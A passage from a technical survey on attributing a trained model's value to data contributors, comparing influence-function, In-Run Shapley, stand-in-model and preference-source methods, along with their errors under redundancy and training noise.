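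On GPT-2, the approximation error for one step was below 10% for the linear version and below 4% for the quadratic one. Wang and colleagues made the linear version almost as fast as ordinary training by reusing numbers that training already computes, while the quadratic version takes about twice as long. The developer has to choose the test cases before training starts, or save copies of the model during training and approximate the scores from them.

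An In-Run score counts only the immediate effect of each training step. If a hospital's records had been missing at step 10, every later step would have started from a different model, and the score ignores this. So the score describes how the loss fell in the actual run, and it may not match what the other hospitals would have achieved without that one.

### From records to contributors

Influence function and TracIn scores are linear in the training gradient, and the gradient of a hospital's total loss is the sum of its records' gradients. Adding up the scores of a hospital's records therefore gives the same result as computing one gradient of its total loss and scoring that.

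Storing a single gradient per contributor can take far less space than storing one per record. Keeping a GPT-2 gradient for every text sequence in Li and colleagues' corpus would take about 38 terabytes, which is why record-level methods compress them. Ten hospitals need only ten gradients, which take 1.6 gigabytes without compression. The curvature still has to be approximated with a method such as EK-FAC. But a hospital's single gradient can't show whether half of its scans help while the other half hurt. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) makes this objection to the usual group score, which averages the responses of all members.

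The equivalence fails when a method rescales each record's gradient to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did to stop records with very large gradients from dominating. They found that rescaling gave more weight to very short texts that mention the right name, such as a place followed by a date. Adding up such scores by publisher could therefore favor a publisher with many short items over one with a few long articles. Averaging a contributor's record scores instead of adding them removes the effect of dataset size, but a group dividing revenue rarely wants that.

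Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on the Pile, a public text collection, without its copyrighted parts. They then added up the quadratic In-Run scores within each of the 16 domains, using a mathematical text as the test case. Papers from the arXiv preprint server accounted for a far larger share of the value than of the data. General web pages had positive value in the first few steps, then briefly negative value, and ended near zero. The shares of value leave out domains with negative totals, so using them to set payments would require a rule for those domains.

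Under the quadratic In-Run score, treating a hospital as one player in each batch gives the same total as adding up its records' values. This is because no term in the formula involves more than two records, and the Shapley value splits each pair's joint effect equally. A hospital trust therefore gains nothing by registering its two sites separately. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that splitting raises a contributor's total when the gain from extra data shrinks by a smaller amount each time. In a quadratic formula, the gain shrinks by the same amount each time.

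### Why the sum misstates large or redundant contributors

Adding up influence scores works badly when a contributor holds many similar records. In the toy model, suppose hospitals A and B each hold four records of disease 1, and C holds all eight records of disease 2. The trained confidence is 0.8 for both diseases. Disease 1 is three times as common among the test patients, so the utility is 3 × (confidence for disease 1) + (confidence for disease 2). Each record from A or B then scores 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and each record from C scores 0.02.

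| Removed | Sum of influence scores | Utility lost after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.48 | 2.40 |

The sum ranks C last, although losing C does twice as much damage as losing A or B. Each of C's eight records gets a low score because seven similar ones would remain without it, but losing C removes all eight. Similarly, losing A and B together does five times as much damage as their scores predict.

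The influence scores are also unsuitable for dividing the total. Training raised the utility from 0 to 3.2, but the three scores add up to 0.64. Without the penalty, they would add up to zero, because the gradients of all records sum to zero at a minimum of the loss. In-Run Data Shapley doesn't have this problem, because its scores add up to approximately the fall in test loss over the run.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives a correction for removing m identical copies of a record. The correction divides the summed score by 1 − mc, where c is one copy's share of the curvature in that record's direction. In the toy model c is 1/10, so the correction multiplies A's score by 5/3 and C's by 5, which gives exactly the retrained values. The summed scores rank contributors correctly only if they understate every contributor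 by roughly the same factor.

Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of records from each, with groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. To maximize the estimate's error, they made many of the groups out of similar records, such as those sharing a feature value. The Spearman correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were often much too small.

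Koh and colleagues also tested real contributors, the crowdworkers who wrote 392,702 sentence pairs for a language task. They added up the scores of each worker's examples, and these totals correlated with the effects measured by retraining at between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. These results are encouraging for ranking contributors, but the models were logistic regressions, which meet the assumptions of influence functions. They also constructed cases in which the estimated and actual effects have opposite signs, so high correlations are not guaranteed on other data.

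In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), Basu, You and Feizi proposed adding one more term to the approximation. For logistic regression on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 records, the longer formula matched retraining more closely than the ordinary sum did for randomly chosen groups. In the toy model, the extra term raises A's estimate from 0.24 to 0.336 and C's from 0.16 to 0.288. Both estimates are closer to the true values, but the order is still wrong.

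Later work found the same failure in simple models. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) reports that influence functions systematically underestimate the effects of sets of records and of single records with a large effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that for linear regression, the effect of removing several copies of a record can be arbitrarily many times larger than the sum of their scores. It also describes the opposite case, where removing two helpful-looking records has less effect than removing one of them.

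Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, proposed another correction that keeps the ordinary estimate of how the weights shift but adds the curvature of the test loss, which produces a term for each pair of records in the group. They tested it on groups built from similar records, using six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. The correlation of the plain sum with retraining ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder tasks, and TRAK and TracIn, added up over each group, did about as well. Adding the new term gave the highest correlation in every setting, with a gain of up to 0.67, whereas the longer formula of Basu, You and Feizi was unstable.

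The result matters for hospitals because scans from one site often come from the same machines and local population. But the correction solves only part of the problem. In the toy model, the utility is linear in the confidences, so the new term is zero and C stays last. That error comes entirely from the estimate of how the weights shift, which Heo and colleagues left unchanged.

They also measured how much ignoring redundancy can hurt when choosing data by score. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples and averaged the results over seven tasks. Random examples gave 63.0, those with the highest individual influence scores gave 57.3, and those chosen with the pairwise term gave 66.9. On a school mathematics test, the model got 19% of answers right when fine-tuned on the examples with the highest individual scores, compared with 47% for random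 examples.

### How faithful the scores are

LDS can't show whether scores are accurate for one particular saved model, because the models it uses come from new training runs. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, built a reference for a single run in May 2026. They replayed a run, left one record out of one batch, and measured the change in test loss at the end. They compared this with a formula that follows the missing record's effect through all the later steps. Existing versions of the formula describe plain gradient descent, while most modern models use *AdamW*, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight by that weight's typical gradient size. Deng and colleagues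 derived a version for AdamW. The Spearman correlations with the replayed runs, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried, were:

| Model | Learning rate | Plain-descent formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
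| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the formula for the wrong optimiser roughly halved the correlation for both language models. Even the right formula did poorly at high learning rates, because each step moves the weights further from the point where the approximation holds. Errors also build up over the remaining steps, so the estimates were worst for records used early in training and nearly perfect for those used at the very end. Deng and colleagues found a quantity that can be computed without retraining and predicts the size of each record's error, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89.

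Some of these errors matter less for contributors than for single records. If training shuffles all the data, every hospital's records are spread over the whole run, and independent errors in thousands of record scores partly cancel in the sum. The errors don't cancel if the developer trains on one hospital's data before another's, because the early hospital's scores are systematically less accurate. Ignoring AdamW's scaling is also a systematic error, and it affects In-Run Data Shapley too, which assumes plain gradient descent instead. Deng and colleagues removed one record from one step. Removing a hospital changes most batches, so the approximation has to cover a much larger change, and their experiments don't measure how much error that adds.

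In their October 2026 study of language models, Yu and colleagues found a systematic error that summing can't correct. The usual training loss for a language model is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Its gradient equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, and 1 − p is 50 times as large for a token predicted with p = 0.5 as for one predicted with p = 0.99. A publisher whose facts the model has learned perfectly can therefore receive almost no credit for them.

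In their experiments with invented facts, Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents phrased like the test questions but irrelevant to them. With distractors present, TRAK found almost none of the documents that taught the answers. In one experiment with fifty documents per fact, the plain dot product found 1% of these documents. Using log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and then counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

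Much of the improvement carried over to the removal test on FTRACE-TREX, where the two changes together increased the drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain dot product. Nearly all of this increase came from the log-odds gradients. The choice of tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction.

The distractor result is more worrying for contributors, because a publisher whose articles merely resemble the test questions could receive credit that belongs to a publisher whose articles taught the answers. Adding up thousands of such scores makes the error larger, because each score is wrong in the same direction.

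In their November 2026 evaluation, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They found all the sentences they could that contained a grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model with these sentences and one without. They then took test sentences that only the first model got right. For each one, they ranked the training sentences by the difference between their influence on the test sentence and on a faulty copy, to isolate the pattern, and counted how many of the top ten contained it. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

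K-FAC was the best of three gradient methods on all four grammatical patterns. Of its top ten examples, 86% contained the pattern for sentences like "there are few cars", and 30% did for reflexives. TrackStar, which takes its curvature from compressed gradients, was best on facts, where it scored 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three throughout. BM25, a simple keyword search, found reflexives perfectly but did worse on most other tasks.

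A contributor's score adds up a whole block of data, so a top-ten list is a harsh test of it and averages are more informative. In most settings, the sentences with the pattern had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus, which their contributor would need to be credited for them. K-FAC failed this check for reflexives, though, which suggests that even the total for a whole block can credit the wrong contributor. Each model had only one seed, so chance could account for some of the differences. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that attribution errors could lead to unfair compensation.

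### Whether the assumptions are worth it

The main argument for gradient methods is that they take little compute. They need only one trained model, or one training run that the developer is doing anyway, so they work for language models that nobody will train twice just to value data. They are becoming easier to use. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free library that runs several of them on very large models. Researchers have also applied TRAK to contributors of training images for image generators.

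Contributors can rarely check the results because these methods need the model's weights, which companies seldom publish. Zhang and colleagues trained substitute models on the same data. A substitute from the same family of architectures gave similar scores even when its size differed, but one from a different family did not, even when it was trained on the original model's answers. They also got informative scores from untrained models, which suggests that the methods partly measure the similarity between training and test data, regardless of what the model learned. Contributors can also manipulate TRAK and LoGRA scores when payments depend on them.

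Ten hospitals training a small classifier have little reason to accept these assumptions. They can get leave-one-out values by retraining, which takes 55 runs with five seeds per model, and each hospital holds so much of the data that the approximation is least reliable in their case. For several thousand publishers whose books train one language model, retraining without each publisher is infeasible, and each holds a small enough share of the data for the approximation to be reasonable, unless many of them supply the same text.

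## Scoring contributors with cheap stand-ins for retrained models

Gradient methods avoid retraining by not estimating coalition utilities. Other methods keep the Shapley calculation but replace each retrained model with a *stand-in*, which gives an estimate v̂(S) of the utility that a model retrained on coalition S's data would have reached. The rebuilt models in federated learning are one kind of stand-in, but they require a separate update from each contributor. The methods below also work for pooled data, and researchers have tested them mostly on image generators and language models.

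Because the Shapley value is linear, the errors in the scores are the Shapley values of v̂ − v. If the stand-in overrates every coalition by the same amount, everyone gets an equal extra share and the ranking stays the same. Errors that depend on who is in the coalition do more harm. Suppose a stand-in for hospitals A, B and C starts from a model trained on all the data, and keeps 5 points' worth of benefit from C's scans when C is absent. The coalitions {A}, {B} and {A, B} then each score 5 points too high. C's Shapley value falls from 10 to 6.7, and those of A and B rise from 11 to 12.7.

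### Fine-tuning a smaller copy of the model

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, introduced *sparsified fine-tuning*. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and training a large one can take hundreds of GPU-days. The method has five steps:

1. Remove the smallest weights from the trained model (*pruning*).
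2. Train the pruned model on all the data until it works well again.
3. For each sampled coalition, copy the pruned model and train it a little longer on that coalition's data only.
4. Generate images with each copy and measure their quality.
5. Estimate the Shapley values with *KernelSHAP*, which finds the additive scores that best predict the sampled utilities. It samples very small and very large coalitions most often.

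The method assumes that a pruned model can do nearly as well as a full one, and that a short period of further training erases what the model learned from absent contributors. Lin and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, the error stays bounded as the number of training steps goes to infinity. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the experiments used between 200 and 1,000 steps. With n contributors, the bound also allows the scores to be off by up to 2√n times the typical worst gap between a pruned and a full model, or about nine times that gap for 20 contributors. Agreement with retraining generally improved with more steps, but so did the amount of computation needed.

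The main test used CIFAR-20, a set of 10,000 small training photographs in 20 classes, and treated each class as the work of one labeler. The utility was the *Inception Score*, which is high when a classifier recognises a clear object in each generated image and the images cover many kinds of object. Evaluating one coalition took 18 minutes with a pruned model instead of 98 with a retrained one, and 14 of the 18 minutes went to generating images. With 500 coalitions, the scores had an LDS of 61%, against 71% for Shapley values from retrained models and 31% for leave-one-out. The computing time for 500 pruned models is enough to retrain about 94 models, and even 100 retrained models gave an LDS of only 49%. The shortcut is therefore worthwhile when computing time is limited.

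Lin and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without pruning, which was a poor stand-in for retraining. When they estimated leave-one-out values by fine-tuning the full model without one class, the LDS was −66%, compared with 27% for pruned models. One plausible reason is that the unpruned model kept much of what it had learned about the missing class, so the small differences came from the extra training rather than from the removal.

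On photographs of 50 celebrities, with the diversity of the generated faces as the utility, the stand-in's scores had an LDS of only 26%. Shapley values from retrained models reached 29%, so most of the shortfall comes from something other than the stand-in.

Other shortcuts make each coalition's training shorter or simpler. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, train each coalition's model for only a few passes over the data, with a higher learning rate, and use its early performance as the utility. This assumes that the early models rank the coalitions correctly. Heidari and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a counterexample, because the groups of exercises affected each other differently partway through training than at the end. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) freezes the language model and trains only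 a linear classifier on its internal representations. This assumes that data that help the classifier also help the fully fine-tuned model, which can fail if fine-tuning changes the representations.

### Reusing the full model's outputs

For some generators, estimating a coalition's utility requires no further training. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) covers models that generate images from a prompt, where each contributor's data carry a recognisable label, such as an artist's name. The method uses the full model to generate images only for the prompts that belong to the coalition's members, then measures the quality of that set. Each member's share of the images matches its share of the coalition's training data.

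Suppose three artists supplied equal numbers of pictures, and the full model's images score 6 for beauty when generated under X's name, 5 under Y's and 4 under Z's. The estimated utility of X and Y together is then the average of their scores, 5.5.

The stand-in assumes that a model trained only on a coalition's data would produce nearly the same images for the members' prompts as the full model does. Lu and colleagues call this *stability*, and they prove that the error in the utility is at most the difference between the two models' images times a constant that depends on the quality measure. Stability fails when one contributor's data improve the images for another's prompts. If the model learned brushwork from Y's pictures that it also uses for X, a model trained without Y might score only 5 on X's prompts, but the stand-in would still give 6, so X would get credit for Y's contribution.

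When the utility is an average quality score, the stand-in reduces to a weighted average of the scores under each name. An artist's value then depends only on the quality of the images under each name and the number of pictures each artist supplied. The method also needs labels that separate the contributors. It could not distinguish two hospitals whose scans carry the same caption, and a publisher's books rarely correspond to a particular set of prompts.

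Evaluating each coalition still takes some minutes of image generation, so Lu and colleagues want accurate Shapley values from a few hundred coalitions. They fit *gradient-boosted trees*, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict a coalition's utility from its list of members. The TreeSHAP algorithm then computes the Shapley values of the fitted trees exactly. Unlike KernelSHAP's additive fit, trees can represent contributors whose effects depend on each other.

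They tested this step on invented games with ten players and interactions among up to three players. With 512 sampled coalitions, the relative error was 0.010 for the trees and 0.085 for KernelSHAP. When the players' effects added up, KernelSHAP was essentially exact and the trees were less accurate.

SurrogateSHAP therefore has two kinds of error. Let φ(·) stand for the Shapley values of a utility, f̂ for the fitted trees and φ̂ for the final scores. Then

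$$\|\hat\phi-\phi(v)\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\phi(\hat f-\hat v)\|}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{\|\phi(\hat v-v)\|}_{\text{stand-in gap}}$$

The *fitting error* arises because the trees learn from a sample of coalitions, so sampling more coalitions reduces it. A team can measure it by testing how well the trees predict v̂ on coalitions they weren't fitted to. The *stand-in gap* is the difference between the estimated and the retrained utilities. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this gap, and a team has to train some real models to measure it.

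Lu and colleagues compared estimated utilities with those of trained models for 100 coalitions in each of three settings. On CIFAR-20, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.94 for the Inception Score and 0.98 for *FID*. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The correlation was 0.59 for a model trained on data from 258 artists, and between 0.44 and 0.50 for one trained on data from 100 fashion brands.

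The CIFAR-20 figures probably overstate how well the stand-in works. The coalitions had many different sizes, so a stand-in gets much of their order right from size alone. Each labeler also had its own class, which makes stability easy to satisfy. The stand-in did worse when the contributors' data had more in common, as with paintings from one movement or clothes from competing brands.

The time savings also shrank in the harder settings. A coalition took 11 minutes instead of 234 on CIFAR-20, but 35 instead of 105 for the brands, because generating images with a large model is itself slow.

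### Results on labelers, artists and brands

For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues drew 100 held-out coalitions for each of three sizes (25%, 50% and 75% of the contributors) and trained a model on each. They trained the CIFAR-20 models from scratch. For the artists, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings, and the utility was the average score that an automatic judge of beauty gave the generated images. For the brands, they fine-tuned FLUX.1, a larger generator, on 4,468 product photographs. Its utilities were the diversity of the images and *LPIPS*, a measure of how different two images look to a person. The LDS at half size, in percent, was:

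| Method | Labelers, Inception Score | Labelers, FID | Artists, beauty | Brands, diversity | Brands, LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SurrogateSHAP | 80 | 51 | 39 | 32 | 43 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 40 | −14 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Leave-one-out | 48 | 35 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| TRAK | 24 | 13 | −5 | 6 | 19 |

TRAK's weak results are unsurprising because it uses gradients of the training loss, which measures how well the model removes noise. A change in that loss needn't make a painting more or less beautiful. Stand-ins avoid this problem because they measure the chosen utility directly on generated images.

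Leave-one-out did well with 20 labelers but very poorly with 100 or more contributors, where removing one barely changes the model. It also improved relative to SurrogateSHAP as the coalitions grew. For FID on CIFAR-20, SurrogateSHAP scored 43% and leave-one-out −13% on coalitions of a quarter of the labelers, but on coalitions of three quarters, leave-one-out scored 34% and SurrogateSHAP 24%. This is expected, since larger coalitions are closer to the full set, from which leave-one-out removes one contributor.

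Lu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked contributors and retrained. Removing the two labelers ranked highest by SurrogateSHAP worsened FID by 32%, compared with 17% for the two ranked highest by leave-one-out. Removing the top fifth of the artists lowered the beauty score by 7.7%, and removing the bottom fifth raised it by 3.6%. For the brands, removing the top 10% cut diversity by 17%, but removing the top 20% cut it by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds. The brand ranking is therefore much less trustworthy than the labeler ranking.

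### Why sparsified fine-tuning did worse the second time

Sparsified fine-tuning reached 61% on CIFAR-20 in its own paper and 40% in the later one, for the same utility and the same half-size coalitions. Both papers come from the same laboratory, so an unfamiliar reimplementation isn't the explanation. The settings compare as follows:

| | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 35.7 million weights, no class labels | 10.4 million weights, generates by class |
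| Weights kept after pruning | 55% | 29% |
| Coalitions used for the scores | 500 | 600 |
| LDS at 25%, 50%, 75% size | 51, 61, 59 | 58, 40, 45 |
| Leave-one-out's LDS at the same sizes | 17, 31, 14 | 68, 48, 51 |

The number of coalitions can't explain the drop, because the later paper used more. The utility can't explain it either, because both papers compute the Inception Score from 10,240 images. The remaining possible causes are the model and the pruning. A model pruned to 3 million weights may no longer behave like the full one, and it has less capacity to adapt in brief training. The reference also changed, and leave-one-out scored much higher in the later paper, perhaps because a generator that works by class keeps the labelers' effects more separate. An LDS from one paper is therefore a poor guide to the same method's LDS on another model, even with the same data and utility.

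The 2024 paper didn't test FID, so it has no result to compare with the −14%. KernelSHAP may account for part of that score, because FID was far from additive across coalitions. A linear model's squared error in predicting FID on held-out coalitions was four times that of the trees. Shapley values computed by real retraining, with a budget of about ten models, also had a negative LDS.

This affects the comparison between the two stand-ins. Lu and colleagues computed the sparsified fine-tuning scores with KernelSHAP and their own SurrogateSHAP scores with trees. When they used KernelSHAP on their own estimated utilities, the LDS was considerably lower, so some of SurrogateSHAP's lead comes from the trees. Fitting the same trees to the utilities from sparsified fine-tuning would separate the effect of the trees from the effect of the utility estimates.

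For the artists, the LDS fell from 61% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, but the two experiments differed in almost every way. In 2024, all 258 artists shared one prompt, the team trained only a small set of added weights, and the utility was the 90th percentile of the beauty scores of 50 images. In 2026, the prompts named the artist, the team retrained the whole generator, and the utility was the mean over 150 images. The 61% is also uncertain, because one table in the 2024 paper lists it for fine-tuning without pruning and gives 52% for the pruned version.

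### Finding the hospital behind a spurious correlation

Contributor scores can also locate the source of a fault. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 close-up images of skin lesions from ten hospitals, with captions that named the hospital. They had balanced the images from each hospital by patient sex and by diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer. They then ran two classifiers on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma. The two predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.21, when it should have been close to zero.

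They used this correlation as the utility, estimated it for 100 coalitions from 256 generated images each, and scored the hospitals. Hospital 7 had the highest score. Its images often showed body hair, which is more common in images of men, and dark pigment, which is associated with melanoma. When they left out Hospital 7 and fine-tuned again, the correlation fell to 0.0005. When they instead left out Hospital 10, where the sex and melanoma labels were most strongly correlated, it fell only to 0.11.

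The labels were a poor guide, probably because the utility pools images from all sites. If one hospital's images look more male and more cancerous than the other hospitals' images, they create a correlation between sex and disease in the pool, even if the two are unrelated within that hospital. A stand-in that mixes the hospitals' images can detect that correlation.

The evidence that Hospital 7 was involved is good, but the evidence that it was a better choice than Hospital 10 is weaker. If Lu and colleagues also used 256 images for this check, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.0005 could be chance. The p-value of 0.0004 that they report for the near-zero correlation can't be right, because a correlation that small would need about 50 million images to reach it. With ten hospitals and a light fine-tuning method, they could also have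 retrained once without each hospital, which takes ten runs and needs no assumption about stability.

### Adding up language models trained on one source each

For language models, one stand-in needs only a single trained model per contributor. It applies to *preference data*, which consist of prompts with a better and a worse response. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with a starting model. Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025), in *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, noticed that the effects of different sources add up if you train on them in sequence, using the previous model as the new starting point each time.

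Let π₀ be the base model and π_i the model trained on source i alone. For a prompt x and a complete response y, the model for coalition S then satisfies

$$\log \pi_S(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log \pi_i(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr] + \text{constant}$$

where the constant depends only on the prompt. Suppose the base model finds two responses equally likely. Training on source A alone makes the first response twice as likely as the second, and training on source B alone makes it three times as likely. The formula makes it six times as likely for A and B together. Nine sources need nine training runs instead of 511.

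The formula is exact only if the model is trained on the sources in sequence and every training run reaches its optimum. Most developers would instead pool the sources. If B's data are an exact copy of A's, pooling them doesn't change the optimum, so the first response stays twice as likely. Training in sequence applies the same change again, making it four times as likely. The formula therefore gives a redundant source credit for adding something new, which is correct for a developer who trains in sequence but can badly overrate the source in a pooled model.

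In a later version of the paper, Tamine and colleagues tested how well the formula works under real, imperfect training. They split a public preference dataset into nine sources by origin and used four base models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. For coalitions of three, six and nine sources, they trained models on the sources one after another, in three different orders. They compared how strongly each model preferred the better response on held-out prompts. The difference between the formula's predictions and the trained models was at most twice the difference between two runs with different seeds. The same was true of the difference between models trained in different orders.

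That is encouraging, but it tests the preferences on individual prompts, not the contributors' scores. An error of twice the training noise matters mainly for sources with small effects. In the valuation with Qwen2.5, several of the nine sources had Shapley values close to zero, so errors of this size could easily change their order.

The formula also can't generate text, because it only gives a relative score for a complete response. Writing a response requires the probability of each next word, which depends on all the ways the text could continue. Tamine and colleagues worked around this by preparing a fixed set of candidate responses for each prompt. For each coalition, they picked the candidate with the highest reconstructed score and had a separate model grade it. A coalition gets no credit for a response it would have written if that response isn't among the candidates.

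The first version of the paper did generate text, by combining the small sets of added weights trained on each of four sources. This is a further approximation, because adding networks' weights together doesn't add their outputs. With four sources and a 135-million-weight model, retraining it on each of the 15 coalitions of sources would have been feasible and would have tested the scores directly.

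## Correcting the check for training noise and small samples

Training noise adds errors to the reference values from retrained models. These errors usually lower the correlation between a method's scores and the reference, so an accurate method can look mediocre, but in some test designs they raise it.

### How much rankings change with the seed

In 2022, *Data Banzhaf*, by Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia, calculated the values of individual CIFAR-10 photographs five times, changing only the random seed. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. For any cut-off up to the top half, fewer than 10% of the photographs above it stayed above it in all five runs. The values of mislabelled photographs also largely overlapped with those of correctly labelled ones.

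One could redefine the utility v(S) of a coalition S as its expected performance over all seeds. This gives v(S) a definite value, but estimating it takes several training runs per coalition. Wang and Jia considered that too much computation, and proposed the Banzhaf value instead because its rankings are more robust to noise in the utilities.

Training noise also affects attribution scores. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that variation from random starting weights and batches often hides the influence of a single training example. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence across runs were rare, and the paper recommends trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

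Training noise should affect the check less for whole contributors than for single photographs, because the effect of removing data grows with the amount removed while the noise stays about the same. Removing 5,000 photographs would typically have about 70 times the effect of removing one if their individual effects were unrelated, and the factor could approach 5,000 if most of those effects were in the same direction.

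*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimates how reliably a single training run shows the effect of a change to the training data, using sources such as algebra and calculus sets. Reliability here is the share of variance that comes from real differences and not from the random seed. It was 0.80 for changes to the composition of the data, which is the relevant kind of change for valuing contributors, and 0.52 for changes to their order.

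Even large contributors are hard to rank when their values are close together. Suppose the performance of each model trained for hospitals A, B and C has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. A's Shapley value is 1 point higher than C's, and that difference also has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a reference with one seed ranks C above A about 16% of the time. With five seeds, this falls to about 1%. The leave-one-out values of C and A differ by 8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so their order almost never changes. Leave-one-out is therefore more stable than the Shapley value here, the reverse of the result for single photographs.

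Besides varying with the seed, federated scores can change with the rule the server uses to combine updates. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* reports that this rule strongly affects round-by-round Shapley scores, even though most rules produce similarly accurate models. *FedRandom* treats the scores under different rules as noisy samples of one underlying contribution and averages them. Averaging makes sense if the contributors regard the rules as interchangeable. But each rule is a different training procedure, so a contributor's actual value may differ between them. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the rules share.

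### What averaging over seeds does

Averaging a utility over R independent seeds divides its variance by R, and the same holds for repeated draws of data. In Jia and Pei's example of three data providers, the second and third had average Shapley values of 2.75 and 3.5 over two draws. Their variances between draws were 1.125 and 2, so the averages have standard errors of 0.75 and 1. Two draws are therefore too few to say which of these two providers is worth more.

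A seed controls several random choices, and fixing only one of them leaves much of the variation between runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied these choices separately for an image generator. Changing only the starting weights produced about 67% of the usual standard deviation between runs, and changing only the random noise in the training loss produced about 77%. The same starting weights could produce one of the three best models with one data order and noise draw, and one of the three worst with another. A team that gives every coalition the same starting weights therefore still has to average over the other choices or keep those the same across coalitions too.

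Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the trained model itself as a random draw. Training on a dataset gives a distribution of possible models, and removing data changes that distribution. This suggests several ways to measure influence:

- *Mean influence* is the change in the average result.
- *Variance influence* is the change in how much results vary between runs.
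- *Wasserstein influence* measures how far the results in one distribution have to move to match the other, so it responds to changes in both the average and the spread.

They used this framework to reconsider earlier reports that influence functions can't predict leave-one-out retraining. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, removed single records, and compared the influence functions' predictions with the outputs of retrained models. The correlation was close to zero with one run per model, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even without pairing the seeds of the full and retrained models. They concluded that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with a reference that uses few seeds is therefore weak evidence against a method.

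The LDS tests only mean influence, and the other measures can rank data quite differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a different random tenth of the training data 20 times and trained 50 models on each remainder. They then compared the most influential tenth of these removals under each measure. The top tenths by mean and Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on handwritten digits. The top tenths by mean and variance influence overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give.

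If the utility is expected accuracy, a hospital whose data make accuracy vary less between training runs, without changing the average, has a value of zero. A federation that trains its model only once might still want to reward that hospital. Measuring its contribution would require training each coalition's model with many random seeds. Of the methods Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, only *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of missing data through every later training step, could predict changes in variance.

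### How noise lowers the correlation

In November 2026, Vary and colleagues showed how much training noise lowers the LDS, and how to correct it. Their starting point is a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let the *noise ratio* λ be the variance of utility between seeds on the same coalition, divided by the variance of expected utility between coalitions. With R seeds per coalition,

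$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Noise unrelated to the scores leaves the covariance, the numerator of the Pearson correlation, unchanged on average. But it increases the variance of the measured utilities by a factor of 1 + λ/R, so the denominator grows and the correlation shrinks, an effect called *attenuation*.

To measure λ, Vary and colleagues trained 8,000 to 12,000 models for each of three tasks, always on random halves of the data. The table gives the median noise ratio over test cases, and what a true correlation of 0.60 would look like with different numbers of seeds:

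| Task and model | Noise ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, network trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
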